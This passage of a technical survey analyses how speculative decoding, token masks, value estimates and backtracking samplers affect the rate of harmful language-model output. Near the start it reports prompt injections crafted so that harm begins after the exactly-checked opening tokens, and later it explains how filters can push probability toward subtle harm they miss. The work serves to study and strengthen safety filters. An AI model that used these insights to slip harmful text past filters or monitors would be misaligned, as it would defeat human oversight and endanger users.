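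Prompt injections were harder to correct. With four exact tokens, average retention reached about 0.91 for Qwen3 and 0.90 for Llama 3. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of injections in long tasks with tools, one exact token raised retention from 0.70 to 0.81 for Qwen3. In such tasks, the model may make the decisive choice well after the reply has begun.

Zhang and colleagues tested this weakness with 200 prompt injections designed so that the harmful part of the reply starts after the 12-token checked opening. With Qwen3, the attacks succeeded 58.5 per cent of the time against relaxed decoders, 39.5 per cent with SecureSD and 37.5 per cent against the target alone. With Llama 3, the rates were 64, 45 and 42 per cent. They attribute SecureSD's lasting benefit to the opening's style. After an opening in the target's style, the draft model's harmful continuations differ more from what the target would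 write, so even a relaxed verifier rejects more of them.

This explanation depends on the relaxed rule still being able to reject. The guarantee covers only the first $L$ tokens, which follow $p$ exactly. After that, the chance of harm depends on how the relaxed decoder continues from those openings. If the deviation is 0.05 and the sensitivity 0.001 at each of the remaining 988 positions of a 1,000-token reply, the drift bound still allows the chance of harm to rise by about 5 percentage points, and a rule without a cap may deviate by much more than 0.05. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are a particular concern, because whether they refuse may not be determined until hundreds of tokens into the text, after exact checking has stopped.

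## Token vetoes that leave whole-sequence harm uncontrolled

Many relaxed decoders check the opening tokens exactly and then rely on a veto, as do safety filters that block tokens during generation. A veto controls which tokens can appear but not how often each complete text appears, so these systems can produce harmful text much more often than the target model does.

### Ten plausible tokens in a row

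Suppose the target model generates ten tokens, each equally likely to be A or B, and only the text of ten As is harmful. The target produces that text once in 1,024 replies on average. The draft model always proposes A, and the veto accepts any token with a target probability above 0.3. Each A has a target probability of 0.5, so the veto accepts them all and every reply is harmful.

The exact rule accepts a drafted A half the time and otherwise replaces it with B. The harmful text then appears in one of every 1,024 replies on average, even though the draft model always proposes it.

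Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. In this example, any threshold below 0.5 gives the same result, and any threshold above it rejects every token, so drafting saves no time. In general, a threshold of $\tau$ allows the draft model to always produce a $T$-token text whose probability under the target is barely above $\tau^T$. With a threshold of 0.9 and 100 tokens, the target might write that text only about once in 38,000 replies.

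Testing the whole text's probability would also fail, because the target gives ten As exactly the same probability as any other ten-token text. No single reply looks wrong because the error is in how often the text appears, and correcting that requires comparing $p$ with $q$.

### Masking visible harm can raise hidden harm

The next problem arises even without a draft model. Suppose the target generates the text itself, and a mask deletes forbidden tokens from each next-token distribution. Without the mask, the target would start 10 per cent of its replies with X. The token after X would then have a 99 per cent chance of being a harmful one that the mask deletes and a 1 per cent chance of being a harmful one that the mask misses. All other replies are harmless.

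| | Visible harm | Subtle harm | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 9.9% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Target with a mask | 0 | 10% | 90% |
| Discarding bad replies and starting again | 0 | 0.11% | 99.89% |

The mask allows the opening X because X is not bad in itself. After X, it forbids the visibly bad token, and all of that token's probability goes to the subtly bad one. Total harm stays at 10 per cent, but the filter no longer detects any of it. If the decoder instead discards every reply that contains the visibly bad token, 90.1 per cent of replies remain, and 0.11 per cent of those (0.1/90.1) are subtly harmful.

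*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a real case from code completion. A model had to call a function that computes the rank of a matrix, using a version of PyTorch that no longer includes `matrix_rank`. Without a mask, the model gave the obsolete name a probability of 57.44 per cent, its replacement `linalg.matrix_rank` 19.21 per cent, and the unrelated `matrix_power` 0.20 per cent. The mask allowed the model to begin with "matrix", since other valid names do, and then blocked "rank", which had 99.59 per cent of the probability at that point. As a result, the model produced `matrix_power` 57.70 per cent of the time.

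Masking can still reduce failures, though starting again after each error can reduce them further. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, masked tokens that would refer to functions or variables that don't exist, using a detector that deliberately let doubtful cases through. On the 233 programming tasks where the choice of method changed at least one output of a 15-billion-parameter model, undefined names caused 16.9 per cent of programs to fail without masking and 7.0 per cent with it. The failure rate was 2.4 per cent for a sampler that used the same detector but started again after each error.

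### Vetoes that come too late

Some harm builds up gradually. The same target model again chooses A or B ten times, but each A now adds one detail of a dangerous procedure. The filter classifies a reply as harmful once it contains eight details, which happens in 56 of 1,024 replies (5.5 per cent). The mask does nothing until the reply contains seven As, and then it allows only Bs.

Replies with exactly seven details then make up 17.2 per cent of the output, compared with 12.4 per cent if the decoder discards harmful replies and starts again. The target alone writes seven or more details in 17.2 per cent of its replies, so if seven details are enough to cause harm, the mask has not reduced the share of harmful replies.

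When a token fails the test, the decoder has already fixed everything before it. Melcer and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to write without a particular vowel and masked every token that would introduce it, so the model would start a word that it could not finish. Its instructions for tying a tie without the letter I describe a "necktube" and give lengths in "unches". A history of artificial intelligence without the letter A uses similar-looking Cyrillic letters instead. None of the masked texts contained the forbidden vowel, but human raters gave them 2.32 out of 3 for following the intent of the rule and 3.56 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.68 for the quality of unmasked text. A safety filter that blocks particular strings can produce similar evasion without any intent by the model, because masking moves probability to whatever the filter does not detect.

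Delaying a veto sometimes makes sense because it reduces false alarms. An undefined name in an unfinished Python program may not be an error, since later code can define it, so the detector of Melcer and colleagues allows it. A filter for medical myths might likewise wait for a refutation. However, the decoder will have committed to more text by the time a delayed veto acts.

### The distortion as a product

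The size of the distortion has a simple formula. Let $S$ be the set of finished texts in which every token passes the test. At each position, let $Z_t$ be the total probability that the target gives to the allowed tokens. The mask divides the probability of each allowed token by $Z_t$, so its distribution $m$ over the texts in $S$ is

$$m(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{Z_t}=\frac{p(x)}{\prod_t Z_t}.$$

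Discarding every text outside $S$ gives the true conditional distribution, $p(x\mid S)=p(x)/p(S)$. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{m(x)}{p(x\mid S)}=\frac{p(S)}{\prod_t Z_t}.$$

Conditioning divides the probability of every surviving text by the same number, so their relative frequencies stay the same. Masking divides each text's probability by a product of normalising constants, and that product varies between texts. For the subtly harmful reply, the constants are 1 at the opening and 0.01 after X, so masking makes the reply 100 times as likely as it is under the target and 90 times as likely as it would be under conditioning.

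*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that doesn't involve harm. A model writes three random bits, and the constraint requires exactly one 1. The valid texts 001, 010 and 100 should each have a probability of one third, but masking produces 100 half the time and the others a quarter of the time each. For 100, the mask removes half the probability at the second and third positions, which leaves a product of 1/4. For each of the others, it removes half only at the third position, which leaves 1/2. Renormalizing divides each text's original probability of 1/8 by its product, so 100 ends up twice as likely as either of the others.

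No $Z_t$ is greater than 1, so no surviving text becomes less likely than it was under the target. A mask can therefore never reduce the harm that it fails to recognise. The probability it adds to surviving texts comes from the texts it removed, which limits the increase:

$$p(H\cap S)\;\le\; m(H)\;\le\; p(H\cap S)+1-p(S).$$

The term $p(H\cap S)$ is the probability of missed harm under the target. The example with X reaches the upper limit, since 0.1 per cent plus the 9.9 per cent removed is 10 per cent.

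If the mask removes only harmful texts, the upper limit equals $p(H)$, so masking cannot make harmful output more likely than it is under the target. Masking can increase harm if it also removes harmless texts. For example, if the flagged token after X belongs to a harmless safety warning, the target alone produces harmful text 0.1 per cent of the time, and the masked decoder does so 10 per cent of the time.

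### Weighting each token by its chance of survival

A decoder can also condition on the whole text while still writing one token at a time. Alpay and Senturk define the survival probability $h$ of a prefix as the chance that the target, continuing without a mask, ends with an acceptable text. By Bayes' rule, the correct next-token distribution is

$$p(v\mid x_{<t},S)=p(v\mid x_{<t})\,\frac{h(x_{<t}v)}{h(x_{<t})}.$$

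When we multiply these terms along a text, the intermediate survival probabilities cancel. This leaves only $1/p(S)$, the same factor we get from discarding whole texts. In the example, $h$ is 0.01 after X, 1 after any other opening, and 0.901 before the first token. The probability of opening with X should therefore fall from 10 per cent to 0.1 × 0.01/0.901, or 0.11 per cent.

Masking conditions on the next token passing the test, whereas the formula conditions on the finished text being acceptable. Alpay and Senturk prove that the two agree at a given prefix exactly when every allowed token has the same survival probability. Bias therefore comes from differences in survival probability between allowed tokens, and a severe constraint need not cause any. If every token has a 1 per cent chance of being an error whatever came before, masking is exact, even though very few long texts would survive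 without masking.

They also prove that the KL divergence of the masked next-token distribution from the correct one is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest survival probability to the smallest. This bound can be loose because it doesn't depend on how often the model takes the worst branch. For the first token in the example, the bound is 4.6 nats, but the true divergence is 0.36 nats.

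Masked diffusion language models fill in many positions at each step instead of writing from left to right. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) shows that for these models, sampling exactly from the constrained distribution at every step still biases the finished text. Each step counts valid continuations as if the model's current predictions were final, but the model keeps only some of the sampled tokens and then predicts the rest again.

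### Starting again and what it costs

Discarding unacceptable texts and starting again does not require knowing $h$. Each attempt succeeds with probability $p(S)$, so the average number of attempts is $1/p(S)$, which is only 1.11 in the example with X.

The number of attempts needed grows quickly for long texts under a difficult constraint. Melcer and colleagues consider a model that makes an error with probability $e$ at each token. A text of $T$ tokens then takes $1/(1-e)^T$ attempts on average. At an error rate of 1 per cent, that is 7.5 attempts for 200 tokens and about 23,000 for 1,000. In their vowel experiment, the sampler that started again after each error averaged 321 model calls per token of finished text, and often hit its limit of 2,000 calls with only a few words written. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025)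 asked Llama 3.1 8B for test scripts for the SQLite database and found that only 2 of 500 satisfied the grammar.

Discarding rejected replies and sampling again would add little computation if a safety filter stopped only one ordinary reply in 1,000, but users would have to wait for the complete reply because the filter might reject it at any later token. Suppose, however, that a jailbreak makes 98 per cent of replies visibly harmful, 1 per cent subtly harmful and 1 per cent harmless. If the filter catches only the visibly harmful replies, the decoder needs 50 attempts on average, and half of the replies it returns are harmful. The decoder samples exactly from the texts that the filter accepts, but those include the harmful texts that the filter misses.

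*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of attempts without losing exactness. After each attempt, the sampler records in a tree all the forbidden next tokens at every position in the text, including those the model didn't choose, and subtracts their probability from future attempts. The remaining texts keep their relative probabilities, so every accepted text, including the first, follows $p(x\mid S)$.

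In an illustration with a small arithmetic grammar, the new sampler uses one failed attempt to remove 63 per cent of the total probability from future attempts. A simpler sampler that records only the failure itself removes 9 per cent. When used to generate software test inputs, the simpler sampler sometimes still rejected more than 99 per cent of attempts after 1,000 samples, whereas the new one rejected 70 to 95 per cent after 100. The benefit builds up over repeated samples from one prompt, as when a developer needs hundreds of test programs. A chat service usually needs only one reply to each prompt, so it would gain much less.

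### How grammar tools correct the bias

Researchers have measured masking bias most carefully for grammars, where a parser can label every finished text correctly. Drawing more masked samples doesn't reduce this bias. Li and colleagues show how much it can affect accuracy in a test where models had to name the right function in the TensorFlow library and only the mask had information about the installed version. DeepSeek Coder succeeded 6 per cent of the time without a mask and 11 per cent with one. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the decoder could also go back and change earlier tokens, a technique discussed in the next section. On 1,000 files from GitHub, the same change raised the success rate from 31 to 42 per cent.

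Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues correct masked samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that reaches a target distribution through repeated random replacements. In its simplest version, the decoder holds one masked text $x$, generates another masked text $y$ from scratch, and replaces $x$ with $y$ with probability

$$\min\Big(1,\frac{p(y)\,m(x)}{p(x)\,m(y)}\Big)=\min\Big(1,\frac{\prod_t Z_t(y)}{\prod_t Z_t(x)}\Big).$$

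The formula for $m$ gives the second form, which no longer contains the unknown $p(S)$. In the example with X, a decoder that holds the subtly harmful reply always accepts a harmless replacement, but it accepts a proposed change in the other direction only one time in a hundred. Subtle harm falls from 10 per cent to 1.09 per cent after one round, 0.21 per cent after two and 0.12 per cent after three, approaching the correct 0.11 per cent.

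On grammar benchmarks for program synthesis, ten rounds reduced the measured KL divergence by a factor of about five compared with masking. Versions that keep part of the current text and rewrite the rest reduced it by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4. SQLite test inputs from one of these versions exercised 33.7 per cent of the program's branches, compared with 28.3 per cent for masked samples. However, each round requires generating another text, or part of one.

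Dang and colleagues estimate the survival probability instead. They train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of text model, to imitate the language model. They can then compute the total probability of all valid continuations exactly under the simpler model, if a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states) can check the constraint. The decoder uses this total to guide several partial texts in parallel, then weights them to correct for errors in the imitation. A later section covers this weighting, along with adaptive weighted rejection sampling.

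With 16 parallel texts, this method produced correct function calls for 71.6 per cent of 1,000 queries, against 69.7 per cent for plain masks under the same weighting. It was 3 to 10 times slower than unconstrained generation, depending on the size of the imitation. With only one text, which leaves no room for correction, it did worse than masking at writing database queries (56.2 against 59.8 per cent).

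In the same experiment, plain masks also failed to guarantee validity, the one thing they are supposed to guarantee. About 4.6 per cent of their outputs were invalid, even with 16 parallel texts. A plain mask allows any token that could lead to a valid text of some length, so a model can keep opening brackets until it reaches the length limit. When Dang and colleagues made the mask account for the number of tokens left, every output was valid.

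*The Parser Already Knows* uses little extra computation to estimate whether a finished text will be valid. A masking tool already tracks its position in the grammar, and a small statistical model predicts validity from that position and the candidate token. The model is trained on 1,000 unmasked texts per grammar, each labelled valid or invalid. Across 14 grammars, the average KL divergence fell from 0.16 to 0.04, and generation took 2.5 seconds per text instead of 3.0. The correction was worse than masking on two of the grammars and on one of four database queries, the only one that had to join tables.

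These KL figures are of little use for judging rare texts. *The Parser Already Knows* measures the divergence of the target from the decoder, using only the valid texts among 1,000 samples from the language model. If a text has a probability of one in a million under the target and masking raises that to one in a hundred, the text will almost certainly be missing from the sample. The earlier limits on harm require the divergence of the decoder from the target, and it must account for such texts.

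### From grammars to safety filters

The product formula and the survival identity hold for any set of acceptable texts, so they also apply to safety filters. A parser recognises every violation of its grammar, so when masking distorts a grammar tool's output, the code may be poor but will still be grammatical. A safety filter, however, misses some harmful texts, and masking can make the texts it misses more common.

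A parser can also check whether a prefix has any valid completion. The equivalent test for harm would hardly ever veto anything, since almost any prefix could still end in a correction or a refusal. Safety filters therefore have to act when harm is only likely, which leads to false alarms. These false alarms can raise total harm above the target's.

The size of the bias also differs between grammar tasks and harm filters. Since masking never lowers the probability of a surviving text, the total variation distance between the masked output and the target is exactly $1-p(S)$. In grammar tasks where fewer than one text in a hundred is valid, this distance is above 0.99. For a filter that stops one ordinary reply in 1,000, it is 0.001, too small for users to notice. But in the worst case, a bias of that size can still raise the probability of a missed harm from one in a million to about one in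 a thousand.

The corrections developed for grammars are also harder to apply to safety. Markov chain Monte Carlo needs only the constants $Z_t$, which any mask supplies, but it converges to the distribution of texts that the filter accepts, including the harmful ones it misses. The parser-based method can learn from just 1,000 labelled texts because a fair share are invalid. If one in a million of the target's replies is harmful, 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain no harmful examples.

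## Judging a prefix by where it leads: risk estimates, their errors and backtracking

A mask checks the tokens already in a prefix, but a decoder can also use an estimate of how likely the finished text is to be acceptable. If these estimates are exact, the decoder can write one token at a time and still match a target distribution over whole texts. In practice, the estimates come from trained classifiers, which make mistakes. Some mistakes have little effect, but others accumulate until the output distribution is far from the target, unless the decoder can go back and erase tokens.

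### Sampling with exact values

Let $p$ be the distribution of the *base model*, which proposes the tokens, and let $s(x)\ge0$ be a score for finished texts. The score might be 1 for harmless texts and 0 for harmful ones, or a weight that grows with a reward. The target distribution is

$$p^*(x)=\frac{p(x)\,s(x)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x p(x)\,s(x).$$

The *value* of a prefix, which extends the survival probability to any score, is the expected score if the base model finishes the text:

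$$V(x_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[s(x)\mid x_{\le t}\big].$$

The rule for a single step is the one that removes the bias of masking, with values in place of survival probabilities:

$$p^*(v\mid x_{<t})=p(v\mid x_{<t})\,\frac{V(x_{<t}v)}{V(x_{<t})}.$$

The intermediate values again cancel along a text, so a decoder that follows this rule at every position produces each complete text with exactly its probability under the target distribution.

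Judging prefixes can take far less computation than discarding whole texts. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that picks each token from A, B and C with equal probability. A text is acceptable only if it contains no C. A text of 400 tokens passes with probability $(2/3)^{400}$, so generating whole texts until one passes would take about $10^{70}$ attempts. With exact values, the decoder rejects each C immediately and needs an average of 1.5 proposals per token, or 600 in total. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that a method which can score only finished texts cannot, in the worst case, do fundamentally better than discarding them.

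Greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest value, can fail even when the values are exact. Suppose a model writes 40 random bits. A text that opens with 1 scores about two millionths, whatever follows. A text that opens with 0 scores 1 if its last 20 bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. Opening with 0 has a value of about one millionth, half that of opening with 1, so greedy decoding opens with 1 and ends with a negligible score. Sampling from $p^*$ opens with 0 a third of the time, and those texts always score 1. Beam search, which keeps the most promising prefixes at each step, also discards every prefix that opens with 0 unless it keeps more than half a million prefixes.

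### What a prefix check saves

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li et al., 2025) studies the easier task of producing one acceptable text that the model could have written, with no requirement on its probability. The paper counts how many times an algorithm must query the language model.

Without a check on prefixes, even this can be infeasible. In one construction, the model writes $D-1$ random bits and then a final bit that makes the number of 1s odd, except after one secret string, where it makes the number even. The task is to produce a text with an even number of 1s. Until the algorithm queries the secret string, the model's answers contain no information about it, so the number of queries grows like $2^D$. Botta and colleagues also describe a case with no hidden behaviour, in which the model writes random bits that select items from a list,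 and the weights of the selected items must add up to a given total. Checking a finished answer takes one sum, but finding one is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

A verifier that correctly reports whether a prefix can still be completed acceptably removes both obstacles. Suppose the only acceptable text is a string of $D$ zeros and the model writes random bits. On average, generating whole texts until one is acceptable takes $D\cdot2^D$ queries, while redrawing each rejected token immediately takes $2D$. For 20 bits, that is about 21 million queries against 40. But computing a perfect verifier's answers must be NP-hard, because those answers make the list problem easy.

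Botta and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no verifier has the same bias as a mask. The value function avoids this bias because it measures how likely an acceptable ending is, not just whether one exists.

### A small error at every token

Nobody can compute $V$ exactly for a large language model, so researchers usually train a classifier to estimate it. The base model generates many texts, and the classifier learns to predict each text's final score from its prefixes. Suppose the resulting estimate, $\hat V$, is always within 10 per cent of $V$.

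Rohatgi and colleagues show that this is not accurate enough, using the model with tokens A, B and C. At every position, the target gives A and B probability 1/2 each and C probability 0. If the estimate is exact for prefixes that end in B but too high by a fraction $\varepsilon$ for those that end in A, the decoder writes A with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$. With an error of 10 per cent, this probability is 0.524 instead of 0.5.

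The difference is hard to notice at any one token, but over $T$ tokens the expected number of As rises by about $\varepsilon T/4$, while the standard deviation of that number is only about $\sqrt T/2$. The shift is therefore about $\varepsilon\sqrt T/2$ standard deviations, and the total variation distance from the target grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt T$ until it approaches its maximum of 1. With a 10 per cent error and 400 tokens, the decoder writes about 210 As instead of 200, and the distance is 0.37.

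The probabilities of rare events change much more. Under the target, about one text in a million contains 248 or more As. Under the decoder, such texts are about 70 times as common, and the text made only of As is about 120 million times as likely as under the target. If the classifier slightly overrates a style of writing that tends to accompany a rare harm, the harm can become more common in the same way.

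### An estimate that arrives one token late

In a second example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes random bits, and the target weights each text by $e$ raised to the number of 1s in it. Under the target, each bit is 1 with probability $e/(1+e)$, or 73 per cent. The estimate for each prefix is the true value of the prefix one token shorter, with no random or systematic overrating.

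This estimate is always within a factor of two of the true value, but it is the same for both candidates for the next bit because it doesn't yet reflect that bit. The decoder therefore samples from the base model and writes 1s half the time. Its KL divergence from the target is 0.12 nats per token, or 48 nats over 400 tokens.

A harm classifier behaves this way if it recognises a dangerous step only after the next word has appeared. Its average accuracy over prefixes may look good, but the decoder needs it to distinguish between candidates for the same position. The late estimate still shows whether the previous token was a mistake, but a decoder that only moves forward can't act on that.

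### Why self-consistent estimates are safer

Errors stop accumulating if the estimate is *self-consistent*, meaning its value at each prefix equals the average of its values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The true value function has this property, but the estimate that overrates As by 10 per cent does not. At a prefix ending in B, that estimate equals the true value, but its average one token later is 5 per cent higher, so each new token introduces a new error rather than carrying forward an earlier one.

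A self-consistent estimate $\hat V$ is the exact value function for a slightly wrong score, which assigns $\hat V(x)$ to each finished text $x$. The decoder therefore samples exactly from the distribution proportional to $p(x)\hat V(x)$. If $\hat V(x)$ is within a factor $\kappa$ of the correct score for every finished text, no text is more than $\kappa^2$ times as likely as under the target. For $\kappa=1.1$, any kind of harmful text is at most 21 per cent more likely than it should be, regardless of length.

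One can build a self-consistent estimate from a second language model $\tilde p$, trained to imitate the target, by multiplying the estimate by $\tilde p(v)/p(v)$ each time a token $v$ is added to the text. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains earlier findings that such implicit estimates guide individual tokens better than separately trained classifiers. But decoding with this estimate only reproduces $\tilde p$. The factor $\kappa$ has to hold for whole texts, and small errors in $\tilde p$'s next-token probabilities also multiply along a text. Using a self-consistent estimate therefore requires training an accurate model instead of guiding an existing one.

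### A random walk that can erase tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), that tolerates inconsistent estimates. It takes a random walk on the tree of all prefixes. From a prefix $y$, the walk stays put with probability one half. Otherwise it either appends a token $v$, with weight $p(v\mid y)\,\hat V(yv)$, or erases the last token, with weight $\hat V(y)$. The option to erase is the only substantive change from ordinary value-guided sampling, which uses the same weights for appending.

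The option to backtrack makes the late estimate useful. In the example with random bits, the walk still appends 0 and 1 equally often. But it erases the last bit about 65 per cent of the time when that bit is 0 and only 41 per cent of the time when it is 1, so the 1s survive more often, as they should.

In the long run, the walk also visits finished texts in the target's proportions if the decoder uses the exact score for them. Multiplying all the weights at $y$ by $p(y)$ doesn't change the relative probabilities of the moves, and it gives the move between any prefix $z$ and the prefix one token shorter the weight $p(z)\,\hat V(z)$ in both directions. A walk with symmetric weights visits each point, in the long run, in proportion to the total weight of the moves from it. The only move from a finished text $x$ has weight $p(x)\,\hat V(x)$, which equals $p(x)\,s(x)$ when the score is exact.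 Errors at earlier prefixes affect only how long the walk takes to reach these proportions.

The method generalises the 1989 Sinclair–Jerrum walk. Theoretical computer scientists used the walk to show that anyone who can roughly count a problem's solutions can also sample them almost uniformly, without the counting errors building up.

The main theorem assumes that the score of every finished text is exact and that every other estimate is within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value. The walk then needs on the order of

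$$T^2(1+\varepsilon)^4\ln(1/\delta)$$

steps, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. When it stops, it is at a finished text with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)T)$, and the distribution of that text is within total variation $\delta$ of the target. If it stops at an unfinished prefix, the decoder runs it again, which brings the total to about $T^3$ steps. Making the walk stay longer at finished texts reduces this to about $T^2$. For 400 tokens, that is still 160,000 steps, not counting constants, compared with 400 for ordinary decoding. Each step also requires estimates for every token in the vocabulary, or repeated sampling to avoid computing them all.

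Total variation usually gives a weak guarantee against rare harms because few decoders can make it small enough. Here the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$, so reducing $\delta$ from 1 per cent to one in a billion takes about 4.5 times as many steps. If harmful texts score 0, the chance of harm is then at most one in a billion.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the final score is exact, however. An exact score identifies every harmful finished text, so discarding those texts and starting again would also eliminate harm. VGB is faster than that method only when acceptable texts are very rare. If the final score is also an estimate, the walk converges to the distribution proportional to $p(x)\hat V(x)$. The error then doesn't grow with length, but the walk can still produce harmful texts that the score fails to identify.

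### Errors that are small only on average

Training rarely produces an estimate that is accurate at every prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem that needs accuracy only on average and does not assume exact final scores. At each length, the average of $\hat V/V$ and the average of $V/\hat V$ must both be at most $1+\varepsilon$, where the averages are over prefixes of texts drawn from the target. After roughly $T^5(1+\varepsilon)^6/\delta^4$ steps, the output distribution $\pi$ satisfies

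$$\Pr_{x\sim p^*}\left[\frac{p^*(x)}{\pi(x)}>\frac{48\,T(1+\varepsilon)^2}{\delta}\right]\le\delta.$$

This means that most texts drawn from the target also have a reasonable chance under the decoder. To get one good answer, a system can therefore draw a number of samples proportional to $T$ and keep the one with the highest score, which on average does nearly as well as a draw from the target. Value-guided sampling without backtracking lacks this guarantee, and in both counterexamples, with errors of constant size, it makes at least half of the target's texts exponentially too rare.

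The inequality prevents good texts from becoming too rare, but it does not prevent harmful ones from becoming too common. Suppose the base model writes a harmful text once in a million replies, and a useless classifier rates every prefix and every finished text as safe. The target is the base model's distribution without the harmful texts. The classifier meets the average-case condition with an $\varepsilon$ of about one in a million, because texts from the target contain no harm for it to miss. The walk guided by this classifier converges to the base model's distribution, so the rate of harm does not fall.

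Several conditions that look more natural don't support even the coverage guarantee:

- Accuracy averaged over the base model's texts isn't enough. If every acceptable text begins with a rare prefix, the estimate can be useless after that prefix and still have a tiny average error.
- A small absolute error isn't enough when values are themselves tiny. If only one text out of $2^T$ is acceptable, an estimate of zero for the whole first half of the text is off by at most $2^{-T/2}$, but it gives the decoder nothing to follow.
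- A small mean squared error in the logarithm of the value isn't enough either, even if it holds under both the base model and the target.

Ordinary training limits the average error on texts the base model generates. The prefixes that matter most under a jailbreak may be rare in those texts, so good results on held-out data don't establish that the estimates are as accurate as either theorem requires.

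### Backtracking in practice

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB mostly on small problems where they could check the answers. In one, a language model trained on balanced brackets had to complete an unusual 17-token opening. Each method produced 3,000 completions without access to the true final score, and all the methods that used a trained estimate used the same one.

| Method | Correct | Distinct correct answers | Average steps |
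|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Value-guided sampling, no backtracking | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |
| Highest-valued of 8 candidates for each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |

Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, which saves steps. Picking the highest-valued candidate gives the most correct answers but keeps repeating the same few. In a further test, this time with exact final scores, VGB placed the opening brackets in proportions closer to the target's than value-guided sampling without backtracking did, on every one of 12 openings. The version with momentum was no closer than sampling without backtracking, so momentum appears to make VGB faster but its distribution less accurate.

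Another task reproduced the late estimate with a trained network. The model wrote bits in groups of four or five, and the last bit of each group showed whether the earlier ones had an odd number of 1s. The network quickly learned to recognise a bad group after the last bit, but took much longer to learn to predict a bad group one bit earlier. While it was still learning to do this, VGB needed less running time than ordinary value-guided sampling to find acceptable texts, and its advantage grew with length.

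The gains were smaller with an ordinary language model. When Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the target's distribution of lengths better than sampling without backtracking (an error of 70 against 92), but the two methods showed no clear difference in the types of object or the number of distinct test cases. In a task that banned the letter E, a language model judge rated VGB's sentences more coherent than those produced by masking. The implementation stops at the first finished text it reaches, instead of running for the number of steps in the theorem. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the output, so the proof doesn't cover the decoder they tested.

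Botta and colleagues use a simpler form of backtracking. After every token, a trained verifier checks the prefix. If it rejects the prefix, the decoder erases the last $B$ tokens, fills those positions with the base model's most likely tokens, and resumes sampling. The decoder may backtrack at most $Q$ times per text.

They also used balanced brackets, and collected prefixes after which their model had made a mistake. Sampling again from these prefixes gave a correct completion only 33.1 per cent of the time. Erasing the last token before sampling raised this to 36.6 per cent, and erasing the last eight raised it to 79.0 per cent, so the problem usually began well before the visible error. These tests backtracked once, at a point where the model was known to fail. When a trained verifier decided where to backtrack, up to four times and by six tokens each time, accuracy reached 92.1 per cent.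 On 10,000 new prompts that were unusual but not selected for failure, backtracking reduced the number of errors from 240 to 179 when sampling excluded the model's least likely tokens, and from 462 to 200 when it included them.

The method helped less on a more realistic task. CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter programming model, had to write 800 test cases for a function that appends an item to a list. Distinct correct test cases made up 66.0 per cent of the number requested under the best ordinary settings and 71.4 per cent with backtracking. Backtracking with a verifier that gave random answers achieved 66.3 per cent, and with one that was always right, 71.9 per cent, so a perfect verifier would have added only about 0.5 points. The standard error of the ordinary result was 4.2 points, nearly as large as the 5.4-point improvement.

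This method has no distributional guarantee. Filling the erased positions with the most likely tokens shifts the output towards phrases that are already common under the base model, and the fixed number of erased tokens is unrelated to the probabilities in VGB. The method may produce fewer errors, but there is no bound on how much it can increase the frequency of a harm that the verifier misses.

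### Reading risk from a prefix

The verifiers in these experiments were small. Botta and colleagues trained a single linear layer on the language model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes for each position. Trained on 792 labelled prefixes, this probe classified about 93 per cent of held-out prefixes correctly. In the bracket task of Rohatgi and colleagues, the first mistake usually occurred between the fourth and the eighth of 17 tokens, and the average estimated value dropped soon afterwards, so evidence of failure was available long before the end.

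In the Python task, VGB was more accurate than sampling without backtracking when the probe's input was the average of the hidden states for all tokens generated so far. This advantage disappeared when the input was only the last token's hidden state.

A prefix that leads to harm may contain nothing harmful yet, unlike a misplaced bracket, which is already an error when it appears. Kavumba and colleagues therefore trained their classifier on the harmfulness of likely continuations. Such a probe estimates the value function, and if a decoder multiplies token probabilities by the probe's output, the probe's errors can accumulate in the ways described above.

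### A threshold on future risk

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses the value to exclude tokens instead of reweighting them. Its filter removes any token after which the base model's chance of finishing harmlessly would be below a threshold $c$, and leaves the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged. Among all next-token distributions that exclude the removed tokens, the filtered distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model's.

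Looking ahead avoids the problem in the earlier example, where masking raised subtle harm. After the opening X, 99 per cent of replies were visibly harmful and the rest were subtly harmful. An estimate that counts only visible harm gives X a value of 0.01, so any reasonable threshold blocks X and removes both kinds of harm that follow it. The filter would not help with subtle harm that follows an otherwise safe-looking prefix.

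Einbinder and colleagues prove that if the values are exact, the filter never lowers the chance of a harmless reply. At each position, the average value of the tokens that pass is at least as high as the average over all tokens. Backward induction from the end of the text extends this result to the whole reply. They also prove that the chance of a harmless ending is at least $c$ from every prefix the filtered decoder can reach.

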